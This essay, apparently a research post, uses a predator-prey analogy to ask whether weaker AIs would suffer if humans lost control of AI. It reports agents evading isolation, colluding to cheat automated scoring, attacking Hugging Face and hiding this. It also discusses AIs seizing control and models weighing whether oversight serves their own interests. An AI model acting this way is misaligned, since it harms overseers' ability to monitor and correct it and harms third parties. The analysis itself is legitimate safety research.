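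AI models often fail at games in which they share a resource. The best-known test is GovSim (2024), in which groups of models share a fishery, a pasture or a polluted environment over many rounds. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, and the others failed mostly because they couldn't reason about the long-term effects of what they took. But *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoners were not reliably more cooperative, and others in which capable models failed to coordinate even though they had nothing to lose by coordinating.

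A collapse could also happen because the resource was too small for everyone. *Draining the Energy Commons* checks for this by calculating whether a single planner could have kept the resource going. If so, the group failed to coordinate.

The overuse of shared resources seen in GovSim could hurt weaker AIs even without predation. If a group of strong AIs used up the electricity or chips that everyone depended on, the weaker ones would lose out too, perhaps first. This is more like two species competing for the same prey than like foxes eating birds. But every player in GovSim has the same rights, so the game can't show whether the weak lose more.

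*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* comes closer to the AI argument. In its game, one agent has the formal right to seize everything left in the shared pool, a feature that earlier experiments lacked. But this agent's power comes from the rules, so it may be no more capable than the others. A strong AI would have no such permission after oversight ended, and would have to get its way by being better at conflict. Models may behave differently in the two situations, because they might treat a right written into the rules as a sign that people approve of using it.

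Players may also be able to protect themselves. In one of the games in *Cooperative Profiles*, players can spend some of their own units to punish group members who take too much. Similar punishment reduced overuse by 30–60% in experiments with people. If it worked as well among AIs, weak ones could partly protect one another, as long as they had enough resources to punish a strong one.

### Bargaining between stronger and weaker models

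A stronger model can also exploit a weaker one by bargaining. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), one model buys a product for a customer and another sells it for a shop. Each side gains on the price only what the other loses, so the final price measures bargaining strength. The models differed greatly, with GPT-3.5 the weakest as both buyer and seller. Stronger models such as GPT-4.1, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 adapted their bargaining to the buyer's budget. Larger models generally bargained better, and the seller's model affected the price more than the buyer's did.

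All of these models are now old, so the size of the gaps may have changed. The finding that weak models get worse deals is less likely to have changed, but it isn't evidence of harm to the weak models. Suppose a weak model buying a phone for a customer pays $980 when a strong one would have paid $900. The customer loses $80, and the weak model keeps its hardware, access and goals. The model would lose something only if it were bargaining for resources of its own, such as computing time.

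In experiments from *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), models that had information about what their opponent wanted understood it accurately but didn't get better deals. They tended to use the information to make concessions, often for little in return, and the better-informed model in a pair usually gave away more for less.

This is a reason to doubt that greater ability automatically leads to exploitation. One possible explanation is that companies train models to be accommodating. If so, the restraint comes partly from people, and it isn't clear how long it would last after people lost control.

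*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues the opposite, that a stronger agent is better able to notice a flaw in a weaker one and build a strategy around it. It also describes "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust over many dealings and then cheats when the stakes are highest, which short experiments with low stakes would miss.

Few bargaining experiments match every model against every other. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) includes a set of 540 supply-chain negotiations, covering nine models, two kinds of buyer, two choices of who makes the first offer, and fifteen repeats of each combination. Testing every model as buyer against every model as seller would have taken 4,860 negotiations. The smaller design can compare the models' results, but it can't show how each model treats a weaker opponent.

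### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

The largest known case of AIs cooperating without permission began during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. Between July 8 and July 13, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI's automated scoring worked so they could cheat on the test.

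The agents cooperated closely, sharing discoveries freely, dividing up the work and setting rules for using shared tools. METR's team saw little explicit trade and noticed no agents benefiting from the others' work without contributing. One agent with an unusually large computing budget became a coordinator. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received assignments that traced back to it.

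Also, many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. The coordinator often had other agents recruit volunteers with little budget left. When one volunteer tried to put off its experiment by two hours, another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing left to lose and could help hundreds of others. The volunteer seems to have gone ahead.

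This pressure is the closest thing in the incident to exploitation, since agents with more resources persuaded agents with fewer to take the risk. But the agents didn't differ in strength in the way the analogy requires. About 95% were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of another, GPT-5.6 Sol. Any difference between the volunteers and their recruiters was mostly in how much time and computing they had left.

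The cooperation has several possible explanations, and the incident doesn't show which of them apply. The agents were nearly identical, which is when Hamilton's rule most favours helping. They also shared a goal, finding a general way to cheat that would work for all of them. An OpenAI researcher told METR's team that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in some situations. None of these explanations gives reason to expect similar generosity toward a weaker, unrelated AI with a different goal.

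METR's team used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scoring system and 21 in helping their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and the team didn't check the classifications closely. Still, common interest seems to explain more of the cooperation than altruism does.

Cooperation also broke down at times. Agents overwrote one another's work, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages so that others could check who had sent them. Unrelated AIs would probably need more protection against impersonation than copies of one model do.

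Some advocates of deals with AIs hope that a weaker AI would report stronger ones to people. In July, only a handful of the agents considered telling OpenAI what was going on, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). But nobody had offered them anything for doing so, and they had little reason to fear one another.

People also stayed in charge, though they were slow to notice what the agents were doing. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, and OpenAI later deactivated the main model. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. The agents were trying to get a good score from a system that people had set up, and many tried to hide their cheating from it. Their behaviour is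 therefore weak evidence of what AIs would do without scores or anyone to hide from.

METR's team also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, to read most of the transcripts. The team found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and warned that it might have exaggerated how well they coordinated. The number of participants is more reliable than the accounts of why they took part.

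### Parasites in Tierra

Programs can exploit each other without being intelligent. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Tom Ray described Tierra, a simulated computer in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory. Ray started with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, which looked for an empty block of memory and copied itself there. The simulation introduced random errors, so some copies differed slightly.

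Shorter programs had an advantage because they needed less memory. Some became so short that they lost the code for copying themselves, and reproduced by running the copying code of nearby programs. Ray called these parasites. Running a host's code left it intact, but the parasites' offspring filled memory that the host's offspring could have used.

Other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites. Some of their descendants could reproduce only in groups, by passing control from one to the next. Finally, cheaters evolved that slipped between members of a group, briefly took control, and made the others copy the cheaters' code. "They kept coming up with ways to exploit each other," Ray told the University of Delaware's magazine, Messenger.

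Tierra supports the argument that natural selection could produce harmful AIs that nobody designed to be harmful, but not the assumption that the strong would exploit the weak. The first parasites were smaller than their hosts and lacked an ability that their hosts had. A weak AI might likewise exploit a strong one, for example by getting it to do work that the weak AI can't do.

The parasites in Tierra harmed their hosts, but they also increased the diversity of programs, much as a predator can help weaker competitors by holding back the strongest.

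The comparison with AI is limited because Tierra's programs copied themselves with random errors, while companies make exact copies of the AIs they choose to keep.

### Malware that removes its rivals

Predation is more direct among malware. Some criminals infect other people's computers with miners, programs that use the processor to earn cryptocurrency. Trend Micro's *War of Linux Cryptocurrency Miners* describes miners whose first steps on a new machine include finding rival miners, stopping them, deleting their traces and keeping them from running again. One miner contained code from earlier malware and could remove a broad range of rivals, according to SecurityWeek's *Linux Miner Removes Competing Malware From Infected Systems*.

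Two criminal groups, Pacha and Rocke, used their cryptomining malware against each other. TechRadar's *Cryptomining gangs go to war over unsecured Linux systems* reports that Rocke's miner had a "kill list" of rival programs, and that Pacha responded by adding a way to cut off its competitors' communications. The operators of Kingminer, another network of infected machines, acted more like an animal defending its territory than one hunting. According to Sophos, their malware disabled a vulnerable service that other attackers could have used to get in.

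Predation is profitable here because a miner that shares a processor equally with a rival can double its earnings by removing the rival. The attack takes little code, the victim can't go to the police, and neither miner has anything to trade. Strong and weak AIs competing for the same chips could be in a similar position, especially if nobody could punish an attack.

Mining malware has no goals of its own. People wrote its kill lists for profit, so it is evidence about what people do when they compete for computing power without effective law enforcement. An AI in the same position might instead make a deal to share the chips. The malware also attacks any rival it recognises, whether or not that rival is weaker.

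### What a direct test would need

No published study seems to have removed oversight from AIs of unequal strength and recorded what happened to the weaker ones. The shutdown tests varied oversight, but the peer was passive and by default had the same name as the model under test. The follow-up varied the peer's model family (pairing Gemini with Claude, for example) but not its strength. The bargaining tests compared models of unequal strength, but people set and enforced the rules.

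Researchers could test the analogy directly with a design borrowed from ecology, in which a strong and a weak model share a pool of chips and the strong one can take the weak one's share. In half of the runs, a monitor would stop or penalise theft. If the strong model stole in, say, 5% of monitored runs and 40% of unmonitored ones, that would be evidence for a cascade. Researchers would also need to test pairs of equally strong models. If theft rose just as much between them, the missing monitor alone would explain the increase, and weak AIs would be in no more danger than others.

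One problem is that models may notice they are in a test. In the follow-up to the shutdown experiments, agents in 16 runs discovered that the peer's weights file was almost entirely zeros, and two of them found the script that faked its size. The researchers saw no major change in the agents' behaviour, but a model with something to gain by stealing might hold back if it suspected a trap.

Such a test would also cover only models that people had recently trained. If people lost control, AIs might train their successors, and habits such as making concessions or protecting peers could fade over several generations. Finally, the people running the experiment could hide the monitor or tell the models that nobody was watching, but they could still stop every model in it, and a capable model might know that.

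## How well the ecological model fits AI, point by point

Until someone runs such a test, the argument depends on how closely AI resembles the food webs ecologists have studied. The models of cats, rats and birds offer the most precise comparison, because their rule of thumb also works for AI once its three terms are redefined.

### The rule of thumb for weaker AIs

People restrain weaker AIs as well as the strongest ones, much as the top predator in a triangular food web eats both the mesopredator and its prey. Ending oversight could therefore help the weaker AIs by lifting the restraints on them, or harm them by lifting the restraints on the strongest AIs.

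On the islands, the birds gain from the removal of the cats only if $X > Y \times Z$. For AI, let $X$ be what oversight costs a weaker AI, and let $Z$ be the harm the strongest AI would do to it if nobody intervened. $Y$ is how far oversight holds back the strongest AI, as the share of that harm it prevents. Without oversight, the weaker AI loses $Z$. With oversight, it loses $X$ and whatever part of $Z$ oversight fails to prevent:

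$$X + (1-Y)Z$$

For the weaker AI, oversight is worth keeping if this total is less than $Z$, or equivalently if $X < Y \times Z$.

| Case | $X$ | $Y$ | $Z$ | Loss with oversight | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest AI would do a lot of harm | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| It would do less harm | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Oversight barely holds it back | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
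| Oversight costs the weaker AI less | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Oversight is worth keeping only in the first and last cases. With $X$ at 0.3 and $Y$ at 0.8, the answer changes when $Z$ falls below 0.375.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of the three terms. The terms also have no shared unit. In the ecological models, both sides are numbers of dead birds, but for AI, $X$ might consist of retraining and $Z$ of permanent deletion. Comparing them would require knowing how much the weaker AI minds each. If that AI has no goals or interests, all the losses are zero and the rule doesn't apply.

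$X$ also differs from one AI to another. *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that misaligned AIs without legal freedoms have an incentive to hide their goals, because whoever controls them could shut them down or modify them. $X$ is high for these AIs, but it may be close to zero for an AI that wants what its developers want, since correcting its mistakes would serve its own goals. Kovařík, in *Scheming Is Less Rational than X-risk Tropes Suggest*, adds that replacement by a newer model may look like death to a person but like an upgrade to an AI, or may not matter to an AI with no sense of a continuing self.

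$Y$ is probably lower for strong AIs than their developers would like. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages for days before anyone stopped them. If the strongest AIs can evade monitoring and weaker ones can't, oversight burdens the weaker ones and does little to protect them, as in the third row of the table.

Weaker AIs may also harm one another. When Henke and Bryant removed coyotes in Texas, Ord's kangaroo rat multiplied and crowded out other rodents. One kind of weaker AI might likewise do well after oversight ended, at the expense of the rest. An individual AI would do best if people restrained every AI except itself, but the rule only compares overseeing all AIs with overseeing none.

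Partial restraint, restraint through fear, and relative rank apply to AI much as they do to food webs. The rest of the comparison is less straightforward.

### Who removes the top predator

People, not foxes, caused the decline of wolves. But if people lose control of AI, it may be because strong AIs took it from them. The AIs in charge afterwards would then be a biased sample of strong AIs, because they would be the ones willing to overpower people, and such AIs may also be more willing to harm weaker AIs.

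Suppose that 10% of strong AIs would prey on weaker ones, and that these AIs are four times as likely as the others to try to end oversight. Predators would then make up 31% of the AIs that try. The foxes that benefit from the loss of wolves are ordinary foxes, so there is no similar effect among them. This difference raises $Z$ and strengthens the argument.

Kovařík gives a reason to expect such a bias, in a thought experiment about having been created by aliens while keeping the same values. If the aliens were building a civilization that Kovařík could endorse, Kovařík would probably go along with it rather than take over, preferring a universe in which created beings don't overthrow their creators. AIs with similar values would seldom be the ones to seize control. But if the aliens' favourite pastime were torturing puppies, and arguing with them failed, Kovařík would try to take over,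 mainly to make them happy in ways that cause no suffering, not to wipe them out. An AI that cared about other AIs might therefore end oversight because it thought people were treating them terribly, and weaker AIs might do better under that AI than they had under people.

An AI strong enough to overpower people would already have been under little human restraint. Some of the harm to weaker AIs might therefore have started before the takeover, so the takeover itself would change less than the loss of wolves does. The exception is an AI that behaves well only until it can win, in which case weaker AIs would face all the change at once and without warning.

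### Foresight and bargaining

The ecological rule predicts what happens to wrentits when coyotes disappear, but a wrentit can't want coyotes to stay. The AI argument concludes that weaker AIs have a reason to prefer that humans keep control. That reason can affect events only if the AIs can foresee the danger and act on it. The closest animal example is the moose that moved closer to roads, but those moose were responding to bears that were already there, whereas an AI could respond to a danger that no AI has yet faced.

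Foresight helps weaker AIs mostly while people are in control. They could report a stronger AI or refuse to help it, which would raise $Y$, and they could bargain for better treatment, which would lower $X$. Their foresight makes the predicted cascade less likely, but it strengthens the conclusion that they have reason to side with people.

Bargaining can fail even if both sides would gain from a deal. Redwood Research explains this with the political scientist James Fearon's work on war, which gives three reasons that rational opponents may fight instead of settling. Each side may hide what it knows, they may want something they can't divide, or they may not trust each other to keep their word. Redwood Research thinks disputes over something indivisible are rare and lack of trust is the main obstacle to deals between people and AIs.

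An AI also negotiates from a weak position. By default, it forgets the conversation afterwards, while people keep any information it revealed. Redwood Research suggests letting the AI write a summary for people to include in its later prompts, or training it on documents about the deal. Either way, the AI would depend on the other party for its memory of the deal.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is more hopeful about trust but raises two other problems. Deals may offer little gain to either side, and they may expose people to risks from the AIs that accept them. It puts the chance of a large and easily recognized range of acceptable terms at less than 80%.

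Strong AIs can also bargain, for instance by offering a weaker AI a share of the gains for keeping quiet. The weaker AI could compare that offer with one from people, but no court would enforce either.

### Whether the predator needs its prey

A predator that lives on one kind of prey declines as the prey becomes scarce, which gives the last few animals a chance to survive. Scarce prey didn't limit San Diego's cats, because their owners fed them. A strong AI would be more like those cats, because it would keep the hardware it took from weaker AIs and lose nothing when the last of them was gone.

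The same independence means it may never attack. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that misaligned AIs would mostly coexist with people, but that one could still cause a catastrophe, by accident or on purpose. If they would treat weaker AIs the same way, harm to weaker AIs is less likely than harm to birds, but it could be more complete.

The rule gives the same $Z$ of 0.3 to a strong AI that is certain to take 30% of what a weaker AI has and to one with a 30% chance of taking everything. Only the second could leave no survivors, so a weaker AI that cared about its survival would worry much more about it, and would accept greater losses from oversight to avoid it.

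### Copies instead of offspring

After a top predator disappears, foxes need several breeding seasons to multiply. An AI can copy itself as fast as it can get hardware, so a release could take days instead of years. But the growth would stop when the hardware ran out. Crawley and Tanaka note that scarcity would reduce the number of new agents each existing agent can add. If that number fell to the rate at which agents are lost, the population couldn't grow even if every attempt to expand succeeded.

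*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, whose scarcity limits the production of AI chips, to estimate the maximum number of AI agents that could run at once. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models, or billions on efficient open ones.

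A strong agent uses as much hardware as many weaker ones, so if the same chips could run 100 million strong agents or 2 billion weaker ones, each strong agent added would displace 20 weaker ones. Few chips are likely to sit idle, since Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Strong AIs could therefore squeeze out weaker ones without attacking them, by making more copies of themselves. This supports the conclusion that weaker AIs would lose, but through competition for hardware, not predation. The argument also assumes that strong AIs would want that many copies. Most of today's demand comes from people, and nobody knows how much AI output an AI in control would want.

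Falling costs could either help or hurt weaker AIs. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. At that rate, a task that costs $169 now would cost $1 in two years, so weaker AIs should become very cheap to keep. But some of the saving comes from newer models that do the same work on less hardware. That saving wouldn't help the old model, because an AI that needed the work done would have a reason to replace it with a new one.

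Copying also makes some harm reversible. Anyone who has saved an AI's weights can run it again, while an extinct bird species is gone. The weights of many capable models are public, and Epoch AI reports that the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. A strong AI would find it hard to destroy every copy of such a model. A stored copy may count as survival for an AI that hopes someone will restart it, but it does nothing for one that wants to get something done in the meantime.

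### People make the AIs they restrain

People train the strongest AIs, whereas coyotes don't decide what foxes are like, so some restraint could outlast human control. If training leaves many AIs caring about others, as Kovařík expects, $Z$ would be lower than the ecological model suggests, because the released AIs would be less inclined to prey on weaker parties. This is probably the strongest reason to doubt that a cascade would follow a release. But developers don't yet know how to make such training reliable, and the AIs most likely to escape control may be the ones on which it failed.

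People also keep weaker AIs running. They pay for the chips, the electricity and the repairs, while birds find their own food. Let $S$ be what a weaker AI would lose if that support ended. Oversight, together with the support that comes with it, is then worth keeping if

$$X < Y \times Z + S$$

In the second row of the table, $X$ was 0.3 and $Y \times Z$ was 0.24, so the weaker AI did better without oversight. If $S$ is 0.1, the right-hand side becomes 0.34 and the weaker AI does worse without oversight. It does worse because its provider is gone, which would happen even if no stronger AI existed, so this isn't mesopredator release.

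The size of $S$ depends on how people lose control. If businesses continued under AI managers, those managers might keep paying for any useful weaker AI. If the economy collapsed, $S$ could exceed all the other terms.

### Ranks that change within weeks

Coyotes took decades to become the top predators in places that had lost their wolves. AI models overtake one another much faster. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of ability and records which model has the highest score. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. By June 2026, another 17 models had led, for a median of about seven weeks, and none for as long as 100 days.

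Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, including some within the margin of error, so the real leads last somewhat longer. The index measures performance on tests, which is only a rough guide to which AI would win a conflict.

Even so, few leading AIs could count on still leading when human oversight ended. If people lost control on a random day in the coming year, a model that led for only the first seven weeks would have about a 13% chance of still leading that day. The AI argument therefore applies even to most of the AIs that will at some point be the strongest.

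The Decoder article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that the jumps between leading models have become smaller and more frequent. The strongest AI may therefore have close rivals able to resist it, which makes predation among the leaders less likely. But an AI several generations behind would be weaker than all of them.

But the ranking of AIs might stop changing after people lost control. It changes now because companies compete to build better models. An AI in control could prevent anyone from building its replacement, for the reasons Salib gives that AIs might not want stronger successors, and could then stay on top. In that case, rapid turnover gives AIs a reason to support oversight now but wouldn't protect them later. The leader would have little fear of being overtaken, and so less reason to treat weaker AIs well.

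### Protection by design

Unlike coyotes, which protect scrub birds by accident, people could protect weaker AIs on purpose, for instance by checking how stronger AIs treat them, saving copies of them, or giving them a way to report threats. These measures would raise $Y$ or lower $Z$ without adding much to $X$.

People could also offer to make oversight less burdensome for AIs, whereas wolves can't make such an offer to rabbits. Kovařík suggests starting with easy measures, such as letting AIs end sessions they find distressing and asking them about their preferences, and delaying privacy rights that would make oversight impossible. Kovařík thinks people will owe AIs compensation if oversight turns out to have harmed them, and should set up advocates and dedicated funds now, in a form that nobody can quietly dissolve later. In the table, reducing $X$ from 0.3 to 0.2 is enough to make oversight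 worth keeping even when the strongest AI would do less harm.

Any protection that human oversight now gives weaker AIs is mostly a by-product, like the protection coyotes give songbirds by hunting cats. A company would stop a strong AI from taking a weaker one's chips because the company needs those chips. It would have less reason to object if a strong AI changed a weaker one's goals and made it more useful. Oversight probably protects weaker AIs' hardware better than their goals, which developers themselves change whenever they retrain a model.

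### The strongest AI as a new apex predator

When wolves disappear, many coyotes benefit and no single coyote controls the rest. The end of human control might instead leave one AI in charge. Kovařík mentions both a single misaligned AI that nobody can challenge and a civilization of competing AIs that nobody is steering. The competing AIs look like mesopredator release, while the single AI looks more like one apex predator replacing another.

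A new apex predator would restrain the animals below it, as San Diego's coyotes restrain foxes and cats. A dominant AI would likewise have good reason to hold back other strong AIs, since they would be its most dangerous rivals. The weakest AIs might then be safer than they would be among many strong AIs, and the AIs just below the top would be in the most danger. If so, the third premise of the AI argument could fail for the weakest AIs even though people had lost control.

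A weaker AI would then be choosing between two overseers, people and a dominant AI, and could compare them with the same formula. Suppose the dominant AI prevents 90% of the harm from other strong AIs, which would otherwise be 0.5. The weaker AI would still lose 0.05 to them, plus whatever it lost to the dominant AI itself. It lost 0.40 under human oversight, in the first row of the table, so it would be better off under the dominant AI if it lost less than 0.35 to that AI.

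The harm to weaker AIs could be almost nothing if the dominant AI ignored them, or total if it wanted their hardware. People are more predictable. Redwood Research points out that people have a record of sometimes being nice and keeping promises, and that more of them are starting to care about the welfare of AIs. Many people also share control, so they can disagree about how to treat AIs and change their minds, whereas nobody could overrule a single dominant AI. For these reasons, a cautious weaker AI would probably prefer human control unless it knew a good deal about the dominant AI's goals.

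It isn't clear whether one AI or many is more likely. *What Does an ASI Political Ecology Mean for Human Survival?* gives several reasons to expect many specialized AIs: modular systems use less energy, different environments call for different skills, and signals take too long to cross the solar system for one centre to decide everything. But these reasons don't imply that the systems would have different goals, because one AI could run thousands of specialized systems that all worked for it, as the departments of a company do.

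The short leads on Epoch AI's index are better evidence that there would be many AIs, since several developers would probably have models of similar strength when people lost control. But Redwood Research guesses that a misaligned AI's prospects would improve drastically once it could fully automate AI research. An AI that used this ability to improve faster than its rivals might turn a seven-week lead into a permanent one.

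### Control that fades gradually

People could lose control without any AI taking it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests because of two kinds of human influence. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought, so keeping people reasonably well off helps them function. The second influence is easy to overlook because it has always been present. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century.

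If AIs did most of the work, both influences would weaken. Companies that kept close human control would lose business to those that didn't. The winners could use their money to shape laws and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose control this way without a sudden jump in AI ability or a coordinated attempt by AIs to gain power.

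The analogy still applies if human control declines slowly, but the bias toward predatory AIs would be weaker, because AIs would gain authority by being useful rather than by overpowering anyone. Weaker AIs would more likely be harmed by higher prices. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AIs might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and strong AIs could just as easily outbid weaker ones for chips and electricity.

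Gradual loss of control could also be uneven. Companies have the most to gain from giving their strongest AIs more freedom, since human review slows those down the most. They might go on restricting weaker AIs much as before, perhaps with strong AIs doing the monitoring. $Y$ would then fall while $X$ stayed the same. When $Y$ drops from 0.8 to 0.4, the weaker AI's loss rises from 0.40 to 0.60 (the table's third row), more than the 0.50 it would lose with no oversight.

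If control fades like this, the worst time for weaker AIs could be partway through the decline rather than after it. They would also lose their reason to support human oversight just as it was failing. And there might be no obvious moment to offer people a deal, although a deal is worth most while people can still keep it.

Wolves can return to an ecosystem that has lost them, but people might not be able to regain control over AI. *The enrichment paradox (2026)* models this possibility using the ecologist Michael Rosenzweig's 1971 finding that giving a prey species more food can destabilize both it and its predators. In the model, better AI leads people to delegate more, which erodes their own abilities, possibly to the point of collapse. Human ability is the prey and delegation is the predator, whereas in the mesopredator analogy humans are the top predator. The paper contrasts its result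 with the cycles of predator and prey populations, because in its model human ability can't recover once it reaches zero.

That contrast is weaker than it looks, because an animal population that reaches zero can't recover by itself either, and Rosenzweig's result includes extinctions. Wolves returned to Yellowstone because people brought them from places where they had survived. Human skills could recover the same way if some people kept practising them, or if others learned them again from books. But that would take years, and people would have to start while they could still take back the decisions they had handed over. If every company and country had delegated the same work to AIs, there might be nowhere left to bring the skills back from.
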